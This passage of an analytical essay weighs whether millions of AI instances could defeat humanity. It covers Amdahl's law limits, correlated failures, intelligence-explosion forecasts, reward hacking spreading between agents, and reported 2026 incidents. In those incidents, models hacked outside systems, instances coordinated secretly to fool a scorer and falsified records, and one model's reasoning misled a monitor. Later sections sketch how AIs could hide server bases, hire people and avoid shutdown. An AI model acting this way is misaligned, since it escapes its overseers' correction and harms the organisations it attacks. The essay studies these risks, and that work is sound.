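Large numbers also allow repeated attempts. Suppose an instance has a 1% chance of finding a proof. If 500 instances try independently, at least one succeeds 99% of the time. This works only if something can tell successes from failures. Lean can check a proof, and a test run can show whether a break-in works. Business plans and political advice have no such check, so someone would have to read 500 plausible answers. In practice the attempts are also not fully independent, because a given model always fails on some problems.

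When a developer trains a model to do something new, every instance that loads the new weights can do it immediately. Human organisations have no equivalent way to share skills. What an instance learns during a task spreads less easily, because it exists only in that instance's working text. Another instance has to read it, or the developer has to include it in further training.

Large groups of instances are harder to coordinate because each instance can hold only a limited amount of text at once. If a thousand instances each wrote a one-page report, the reports would total about 670,000 tokens, but each instance in Dean's hardware example had room for only 20,000. The instances would need managers, summaries and departments, much as people do, and details would get lost. They would still have advantages over a human bureaucracy, since they read faster, need no sleep and can replace a colleague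 within seconds.

### What large numbers can't speed up

Some work has to happen in order. An engineer can't test a part before designing it, and often can't design the next part before seeing the test. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967 about computers with many processors, and it applies equally to workers. Suppose a job takes one year, and AI does a share *f* of it *k* times faster. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. The job now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* years, so the overall speed-up is:

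S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

With *k* = 100, a job gets done about 9 times faster if AI can do 90% of it, but only about twice as fast if AI can do half. Beyond a certain point, extra speed on AI's share of the job hardly matters, and the only way to make the whole job much faster is to reduce the share AI can't do.

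Speed and numbers help with different parts of a job. Imagine a project that would take one expert 1,000 days, of which 800 are work that can be split up, 100 are reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, and 100 are spent waiting for experiments. A thousand instances, each working at ten times human speed, would finish the work that can be split up in about two hours. The reasoning would take them ten days, and the experiments would still take 100. The whole project would take about 110 days, roughly a ninth of the expert's time. A million instances would save less than two hours more, but they could run a thousand such projects at the same time if there were enough laboratories.

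AI research provides a real case. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But on an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Putting *k* = 12 and S = 1.9 into Amdahl's formula gives an *f* of about 0.52, as if AI had sped up about half of the research and not the rest. Even if AI did that half instantly, the pace would rise only from 1.9 to 2.1 times the old rate.

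This calculation shouldn't carry much weight. It combines a figure for a very recent model (12) with one for a whole year (1.9). People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. And *f* changes as models improve, because they take on more parts of the job and managers reorganise the rest around them. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.9 is large, and Amdahl's law predicts some gap.

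An expert-level model would by definition do nearly all of the work that people do at computers. The remaining delays would come from the physical world, from other people and, in AI research, from the need for chips to run experiments. Because of that need for chips, Dean gave AI researchers only 6% of his imagined company's computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses a more specific version of the problem, which is that some improvements to AI software show their value only in very large training runs. Researchers may be unable to find or test these improvements without more chips, however many researchers there are. Epoch AI considers the argument suggestive but the evidence shaky, and it sees plausible ways automated researchers might get around the limit.

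Kapoor and colleagues note that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs. They expect the speed of AI's transformation of society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI's abilities.

Their argument is persuasive for lawful uses of AI, but only part of it applies to an attack on people. Much of the delay in medicine exists because society requires consent and proof of safety. Instances working towards a harmful goal would not wait for a regulator's approval. They would still have to wait for cells to grow, parcels to arrive and machines to run, and they would have to hide their work, which tends to slow people down. Hardly any of these delays apply to a purely digital task such as writing malicious software.

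### Mistakes that every copy shares

Human experts catch one another's errors partly because they trained in different places and make different mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a plan, an error has about a one in ten million chance of getting past all of them. But suppose the reviewers are instances of one model, and a quarter of the errors each one misses, or 5% of all errors, fall in a blind spot that comes from their shared weights. All ten would miss those errors, and so would ten million instances, because adding reviewers only helps with errors that some instances would catch.

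Developers can reduce the problem by giving instances different instructions, fine-tuning some of them for different roles or using another company's model as a critic. Computers can also check some results without a model, as they did with the invariant subspace proof. None of this helps much with plans that involve people, such as a plan to take over a country, because nobody can test them beforehand. The instances would also get few chances to practise a takeover.

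Shared weights also help defenders, because a text that confuses one instance or makes it reveal what it is doing will probably work on many others. A conspiracy of a million people would have no such common weakness, although it would be far more likely to include someone who informs on the rest.

### Whether the argument needs superintelligence

Karnofsky says that AI instances would not need superhuman abilities, because large numbers would be enough. History supports the general idea. No individual could have built the atomic bomb or put astronauts on the Moon, but organisations of people with normal human abilities did both.

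Large numbers also can't make up for every limit in ability. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. The crowd could look at many more possibilities than he could, but somebody still had to recognise the best one. A population of expert-level instances would have the same difficulty with any problem that is beyond the best human experts and whose answers are hard to check.

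The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bases its case on AI far beyond human ability. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that such an AI, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. That conclusion depends on the AI finding strategies and technologies that people could neither foresee nor counter, so it doesn't automatically apply to expert-level instances. Karnofsky's population has to win by working faster, being in more places at once and coordinating better, against opponents who understand its methods.

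A critic of MIRI can add that several years of roughly human-level AI would probably come before superintelligence and change the world it arrives in. Companies and governments could use millions of expert-level instances to repair insecure software, monitor other AIs for misbehaviour and study how to make stronger models safe. The first serious accidents might also persuade politicians to act. But this period could also make a takeover easier, because cheap expert labour would put AI in charge of many more systems and leave a later superintelligence with less to seize. The outcome depends heavily on how long the period lasts.

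### How an intelligence explosion would connect the two

The period could be short if expert-level instances set off an intelligence explosion. A developer would have them work on better training methods. The results would let the same chips run more instances, or more capable ones, which would then find the next improvements faster. If this continued long enough, the instances would build a superintelligence, probably with the approval of the company that owned the chips. Someone who accepts MIRI's argument but rejects Karnofsky's would then still have reason to worry about expert-level AI.

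Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AIs do all the research, and it takes them a year to double their own research ability. They now do twice as much research per year. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third about seven. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take less than four years. If each doubling requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better. In this simple model, progress speeds up only if each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the last. The model assumes that a shortage of chips never holds up the research.

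In a conversation recorded by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil describes the version of this idea that needs no extra chips. Computing power and non-synthetic data stay roughly fixed, and better AIs use both more efficiently to do AI research. To count as an explosion, the improvement has to continue over many factors of ten before it fizzles out, so that something like ten years of progress happens in six months.

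### The dispute over pace

Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he announced that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main argument compares AI research with mathematics. AI has become very good at solving well-defined problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, but not at inventing new theories. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, whose purpose is understanding. An AI company mostly wants to know which changes make training cheaper or the model better, and it can find out by experiment. Patel therefore thinks that working through thousands of small questions would be worth much more in AI research than in mathematics.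 He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A friend of his who works in AI believes researchers could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

The critic Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. If a score is a poor guide to usefulness, a research system can keep raising it without making a model more useful. Patel replied that AI research has some measures that are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that improvements tend to spread, as the transformer did from translation to almost everything else. His reply is strongest for the early stage of training, when predicting text is the actual task. It is weaker for skills such as managing a long project, where results take months to appear and may have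 many causes. The rejected papers in Kapoor and colleagues' tests also count against his argument, though those tests used the agents available in 2026 and his forecast is about later ones.

Patel also relies on figures for AI use inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day to over $7,000 during one summer. If all of that money went on output tokens at $30 per million, it would pay for the equivalent of about 80 digital workers per researcher. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, which can grow much faster than the benefit they get from it.

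METR's findings are better evidence because they concern the resulting progress. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes METR's report as a sign that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong.

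The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it is not confident in the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. According to thezvi's account, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping human researchers, and AI makes few contributions entirely by itself. A company can double its pace this way without having started a self-sustaining loop.

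Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be highly confident in an explosion. He gives about a 20% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the "AI 2027" scenario, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge and that even the lower one warrants a serious plan.

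Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it, but they reject the assumption that a superintelligence would easily overcome every obstacle. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet and not as a separate species. Their position allows for very capable AI arriving soon, but implies that the AI would spend years gaining access to the institutions and equipment that give people power, unless it found a way to take them.

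Erdil's 20% is too high for anyone to count on a long period of merely expert-level AI. If Patel's forecast is right, that period might last about a year, leaving little time to use the instances for defence before much stronger systems arrive. If full automation takes until 2040, AI will be expert-level at some jobs and poor at others for more than a decade, and any takeover attempt in those years would have to succeed with instances that still have at least some of the gaps seen in 2026.

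## Judging whether the instances would be turned against people

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs are hostile, meaning that they work to harm or overpower people, and that they cooperate with each other. Either assumption could be false. If hostile instances never joined forces, they would be more like separate criminals than an army. If the instances cooperated only on their owners' business, they would be a productive workforce.

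### Why copies differ from a crowd

Suppose a developer runs 10 million instances, and each one independently has a 1% chance of turning hostile. About 100,000 would turn hostile, and the actual number would rarely differ from that by more than 1,000. The other 9.9 million could refuse to help, report what they see and work for the defence. A hostile instance looking for allies would have a 99% chance of approaching a loyal one first.

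Now suppose that the tendency comes from the weights, which all the instances share, so there is a 99% chance that none of them turns hostile and a 1% chance that all 10 million do. The expected number of hostile instances is still 100,000. When instances fail independently, a small rebellion is certain, but loyal instances heavily outnumber the hostile ones. A shared failure will probably never happen, but it is the main extinction concern because it would leave no loyal instance of that model to resist.

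If failures are independent, a developer who tests 300 instances has a 95% chance of finding a hostile one, but learns little about which of the others are safe. If the disposition is shared, testing one instance can show how all of them would behave, as long as it behaves in the test as it would at work. That is hard to guarantee. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. When researchers altered the inner workings of a test model to make it treat a test as real, it behaved worse.

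Real models fall somewhere between the two cases. A model's weights determine how likely each response to a given text is, so instances can respond differently to the same text. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI populations in which every copy follows the same policy but different copies may act differently. When all the copies face the same situation, running many of them does not spread the risk. Instances doing ordinary work read different things, which keeps their behaviour varied. A tendency that appears only in rare circumstances might therefore affect a handful of instances on most days, but nearly all of them if they all receive the same message that triggers it.

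### Three views of what training produces

Amodei compares three positions on whether AIs would turn on people. According to one, it is absurd to expect AIs to do something dangerous unprompted, because developers train them to do what people ask. There is some evidence that good behaviour can be trained. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* describes how researchers added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including some in fields the extra training had not covered. Amodei replies to the first position that training is more like growing something than building it. Deception, blackmail and cheating have already turned up in tests of models from Anthropic and other developers.

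The opposite position is that training must make AIs seek power, because gaining power helps with nearly all of the many kinds of task they are trained on. On this view, a model either acquires a general habit of seeking power or works out for each task that power would be useful, and it then does the same in the real world, at people's expense. Amodei thinks people who hold this view mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from. Later training seems mostly to select among those characters.

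Amodei himself thinks that models are unpredictable and develop many strange behaviours, some of them coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, or conclude that people deserve to die for how they treat animals. It might decide that it is in a video game which it wins by defeating everyone else. It could also have a power-hungry personality without having reasoned that power is useful. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but considers it a real risk.

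This view is easier to defend than either extreme because it claims less. But his examples differ in how many instances they would affect. If one instance comes to believe the video-game theory during a long task, that is an independent failure, and other instances can report it. A violent personality in the weights would be a shared failure, affecting every instance that runs on those weights.

People who expect AI to seek power can drop the claim that this is inevitable and keep most of their argument. In an interview with Persuasion, Nate Soares cites users' reports of a programming AI that altered the tests it was supposed to pass, admitted the mistake when the user objected, and then did it again while concealing it. He concludes that the AI in some sense knew what its users wanted and did something else. An AI could behave this way without having a single grand goal.

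Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has the best-developed reply of this kind. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He is far from calling a takeover inevitable, but he is much more pessimistic than Amodei, who says humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

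Even a modest chance of misalignment is also worth taking seriously because a misaligned AI might actively resist correction. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* contrasts this with a crashed plane, which stays where it fell, and nuclear contamination, which doesn't resist cleanup. In Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but thinks they could be confusing and ambiguous at a time when companies have strong incentives to deploy powerful AI quickly.

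### How training can spread a trait that nobody rewarded

Part of this disagreement is about how training works, and researchers have begun to study that mathematically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form:

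change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

For example, suppose that in half of its attempts a model takes more access to a computer system than the task needs. These attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the share that take extra access rises from 50% to 54.5% after one round and to about 86% after ten, even though the grader never rewards extra access itself.

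*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the idea on a very simple learner. Traits that correlated with reward became more common, those that correlated negatively became rarer, and the equation closely matched the changes. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not spread, even if it would have been useful. Training can therefore amplify hostility only if some attempts already show it and it correlates with better scores.

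Training on a wider variety of tasks may also encourage AI models to work out what the grader will reward, because doing so helps on every kind of task, while a more specialized habit helps on only one. In the simplified mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training makes this reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare, though the rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be. For real AI models, this link is still a hypothesis.

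This kind of work makes part of the power-seeking argument testable, but it concerns reward, not power. The same reasoning predicts power-seeking only if the training tasks give a model chances to gain power and it scores better when it takes them. If graders catch all cheating, the reasoning predicts honesty. The outcome therefore depends on how well developers choose the tasks and graders.

### Bad behaviour that spreads between running instances

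Instances can also influence one another after training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave instances programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid instructed them not to use tricks to pass the test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 instances of six commercial models. About 80% were instances of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the figures below are for that model.

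When instances worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could see each other's submissions, 94% cheated once the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Rejecting cheats offered limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 instances that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 instances, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted instance cheated in every round and 64 planted instances were always honest. The share of the other instances that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the instances with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

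With the weights unchanged, what the instances read was enough to take the model from 4% to 94%. A population of instances may therefore change its behaviour together even if its weights contain no fixed intention to misbehave. It would be wrong to treat instances that read one another's work as independent.

Honest instances could slow the spread of cheating by warning others. In one experiment, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. But warnings worked much less well once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% still cheated.

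Cheating could also carry over to new tasks. Vaid gave some instances a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those that had been shown an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had never been shown one. The difference largely disappeared when a new instance took over with only the first one's notes. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 instances followed the rule.

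These experiments are weak evidence about hostility. The cheating hurt nobody, and no honest program could pass the test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and a teammate's cheat also showed the others a method that worked. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The example of independent failures depended on a loyal majority noticing and opposing hostile instances. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that the majority would do this. They asked single instances, and teams of nine instances of the same model, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The data made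 it impossible to meet both targets, so the builders had to choose between safety and cost.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single instances' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a developer could not have predicted its result on one task from its result on the other.

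Team members tended to stick to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the whole program, discover that it harmed patients, or fix the harm once they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. Group chat and peer review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one instance in charge of safety, with authority over everyone's work, and have the team's manager write down the safety requirements.

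All the instances were Claude models, and none had a hostile role. Srinivasan and colleagues found negligence, which would hinder a rebellion as much as it hindered the hospital software. It would also hinder the defence, because millions of loyal instances, each attending to its own task, might leave a hostile minority undisturbed unless someone had assigned them to look for it.

### The intrusions of summer 2026

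Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed, within a few weeks of one another, that their models had attacked real organisations' computer systems during tests. Nobody had asked the models to attack those targets. Before these disclosures, critics had long dismissed experiments on AI misbehaviour as contrived. However, many of the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and the versions sold to the public would almost certainly have refused requests to hack.

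In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents. In each, evaluators had given a Claude model a hacking exercise and told it there was no internet access. A configuration error had left the model with access, and it broke into systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The assessment describes two kinds of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued their task recklessly. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps.

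Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between instances. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case and told the model unambiguously that it was affecting the real internet, it always abandoned its original route, which a hostile AI would have had less reason to do. In 22% of replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

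The findings don't rule out that a model could hide hostile aims. Anthropic was assessing its own product, although METR has since begun an independent investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions an incident, reported by Britain's AI Security Institute from its own testing, that isn't among the four cases. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the system to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

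Anthropic's repeat tests are more informative about shared dispositions. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If a developer put a million instances of Mythos 5 in the same situation, hundreds of thousands would probably make the same harmful choice, even if they never communicated with each other.

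The instances in the OpenAI incident did coordinate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 instances that were supposed to work separately found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and used it to help one another cheat on a hacking test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also tried to falsify records of what they had done, though they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

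If the 1,200 instances had each decided independently, with a 1% chance of joining the attack, about 12 would have joined. Most of the activity came from a single model whose instances faced the same kind of test and could read each other's messages. These conditions made them likely to act alike, but we can't tell from the incident how much each one contributed.

Ajeya Cotra, whose report supplied the inputs for Karnofsky's estimate, was one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she describes instances that ended their own runs early so that the others could learn something useful. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant this as an impression of a trend in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not as a probability. Christiano thinks the events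 followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. He says the main differences were that the instances did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

"Hostile" here refers to those two missing elements. The incident makes the cooperation in Karnofsky's premise much easier to believe, because hundreds of instances organised themselves even though their developer had meant to keep them apart. It gives far less support for the hostility. OpenAI calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, but an instance that cheats for a test score would not obviously benefit from human extinction.

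### Whether cheating would grow into hostility

Much therefore depends on whether a model that learns to cheat becomes worse in general, and experiments have had conflicting results. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code in 2025. The model became immoral in other ways too, recommending theft and violence as ways to make money and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Amodei reports that a Claude model that had cheated in training against instructions treated itself as a "bad person" and became destructive in other ways. Anthropic solved this by changing the instructions to permit the cheating.

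In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It learned to cheat readily, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, and it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. However, researchers could get it to do these forbidden things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

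The exception matters for a large workforce because companies are likely to score much of what their instances do. But Qi and colleagues' model had learned to do whatever seemed likely to score well. Millions of such instances would attack people only if something made an attack seem likely to earn a high score. This could happen, but it is a narrower danger than a population of instances hostile to humanity.

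Developers have also had some success in reducing cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other companies' models had rates of 10% or more. But even at a rate of 0.8%, if 50 million digital workers each had one such chance a day, they would cheat 400,000 times a day. A low rate could also mean that a model recognises the test, and this possibility matters more as models become more capable.

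The evidence from 2026 suggests that many copies are likely to misbehave at once unless developers improve training and supervision. It is much weaker evidence that a population of copies would aim to defeat people. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano calls the harms so far very small in scale, but thinks similar behaviour in very powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks might do irreversible harm.

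### People who give the orders

AI instances can be dangerous without being misaligned. Amodei asks readers to imagine the country of geniuses as mercenaries who follow instructions. A person who wanted to do great harm and could command them would then be enough to make them dangerous.

Few people today have both the wish and the skill to kill on a vast scale. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in a million has the wish and one in 100,000 has the skill. If the two are unrelated, the chance that even one of the world's 8.3 billion people has both is about 8%. If an AI gave the skill to anyone who asked, 8,300 people would have both. Amodei thinks people with both may be even rarer today than if the two were unrelated, because people disciplined enough to become experts tend to have promising careers and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions, such as the cult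 Aum Shinrikyo, which obtained nerve gas and killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Developers train their models to refuse requests to harm people, and if a model refuses reliably, every copy of it does. But the copies also share any loopholes, because they have the same weights. Those loopholes would help an attacker as much as they would help people defending against an AI rebellion. People can also remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

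A lone attacker would probably control only a few instances, since renting a million of them takes a lot of money and attracts attention. Only people who run an AI company or a government, or someone who has stolen control from them, could direct the whole population. Amodei lists this as a separate danger, in which a dictator or a rogue company uses the AIs to dominate the world. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order to massacre civilians, but instances trained for complete obedience would carry it out. A developer that makes its models more obedient to guard against rebellion could therefore increase the danger from whoever controls them.

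For a catastrophe, misuse is the easier way to satisfy this step, because many people in history have ordered mass killings. Misuse is less likely to lead to extinction, because dictators want subjects and most terrorists want some group to survive and win. Someone who gives an order that would kill everyone must either want to die along with the rest of humanity or badly misjudge what the order will do. Such people may exist, but they are much rarer than people who want power.

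### Whether different AIs would check one another

If one population of AIs turned hostile, no matter who or what caused it, rival companies' and governments' AIs might still oppose it. Karnofsky grants in his Cold Takes post that this "balance of power" is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new weapons. But if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, he thinks the important comparison is between the number and resources of all AIs and those of humans, whichever company built the AIs.

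This reply depends heavily on its "if" clause being true. AIs from different developers might have goals that conflict with each other's as much as with people's, so a hostile population would have rivals among other AIs as well as people. It could still offer its rivals a deal, but it would have to trust them to keep it. In the OpenAI incident, instances of a second model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, so instances of different models can work together. However, both models were OpenAI's, and both benefited from fooling the same test.

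Amodei gives a stronger answer that does not require the AIs to conspire. Developers across the industry use similar training methods, so those methods may fail in similar ways at the same time. Training is so expensive that most AIs may derive from very few original models. If the available technology favours attackers, a small hostile minority could do enormous damage despite a loyal majority.

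The evidence is mixed on how similar different developers' models are. Models from several companies attacked real systems during tests, which fits Amodei's worry about common failures. But every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became far more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, while the one Anthropic model never did. Vaid warns against a simple ranking, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

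Suppose five developers each run a population of AI instances that has a 1% chance of turning hostile. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five populations turn hostile is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. If the failures are perfectly linked, both chances are 1%. Having several independent developers therefore makes it far less likely that all the AIs rebel, but more likely that some do. This is safer overall only if the other four populations, together with the humans they work for, can stop the fifth before it secures its own computers and weapons.

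## Judging whether software could avoid shutdown and take control

A hostile population of AI instances would start out as software on computers owned by others. It would have no physical body, and people would control its electricity. If either fact is enough to stop it, the argument that it could cause extinction fails, however numerous and hostile the instances are.

### Software without a body

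Karnofsky replies in his Cold Takes post that AIs could act through people, money and machines. Many people already take instructions from someone they have never met, and AIs could win people's help with pay, lies, threats or honest promises of better treatment later. They could earn money through research or by trading on financial markets. They could rent servers remotely, and a human helper could sign anything that needs a person's name. AIs might also directly operate robots, vehicles or drones that already run on software.

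In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, described how an AI could get a factory built before it had any robots. An AI company could hire people who know nothing about construction, and the AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes.

An AI with money could pay people to act for it, just as a rich person in a hospital bed can have a factory built on another continent. But hired people can quit, gossip or call the police, and they will do far more for an employer whose orders look like ordinary business than for one who seems to be preparing for war. AIs could therefore use hired people to gain property and build things, but would struggle to hold territory with them once everyone knew what the AIs were doing. To hold territory, they would need machines that obey them or a government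 on their side.

### Reaching for the off switch

Karnofsky expects that humans could stop an open revolt by attacking or shutting down the few areas that hold most of the servers, which would cause the number of AIs to collapse. In his scenario, the AIs therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a base where their computers are safe. Human allies might own it on paper, or the AIs might stay on a company's machines and pretend to do the company's work. A government might also shelter them. In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies worry most about an escaped AI that allies itself with a foreign adversary.

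The base would then earn money and buy more computers until the losses from attacking it looked too great, as they do for many small countries today. People might know that the AIs there were breaking rules but still disagree about how dangerous the AIs were.

Such a base would be easier to disguise than to hide. At the middle rate used earlier, one H100-equivalent chip supports about 14 digital workers, so a million workers would need about 72,000 chips. Going by OpenAI's power use at the end of 2025, these would draw roughly 80 megawatts, as much as 65,000 American homes. A site that large would be hard to hide, but data centres of this size are ordinary businesses, and a landlord has little reason to ask what a paying tenant's software is for. A million workers would still be far fewer than the roughly 50 million that one leading developer could run, so the base would be safe only until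 someone with more AIs searched for it.

People also need to know which machines to switch off. Kokotajlo thinks governments could fairly easily learn to track where most AI chips are and whether they are running, but that finding out what the chips are doing will take more research. He would like someone to build such a tracking system. Without it, a government could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model but might not find copies running elsewhere.

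Switching AI off also becomes more disruptive as people rely on it more. In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to go back to working without them. The world in late 2026 is nowhere near that point. Switching off every instance tomorrow would ruin some companies and slow many others, but farms, power stations and armies managed without these models a few years ago and could do so again, though less easily with each year of reliance.

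### If people run only a few AIs

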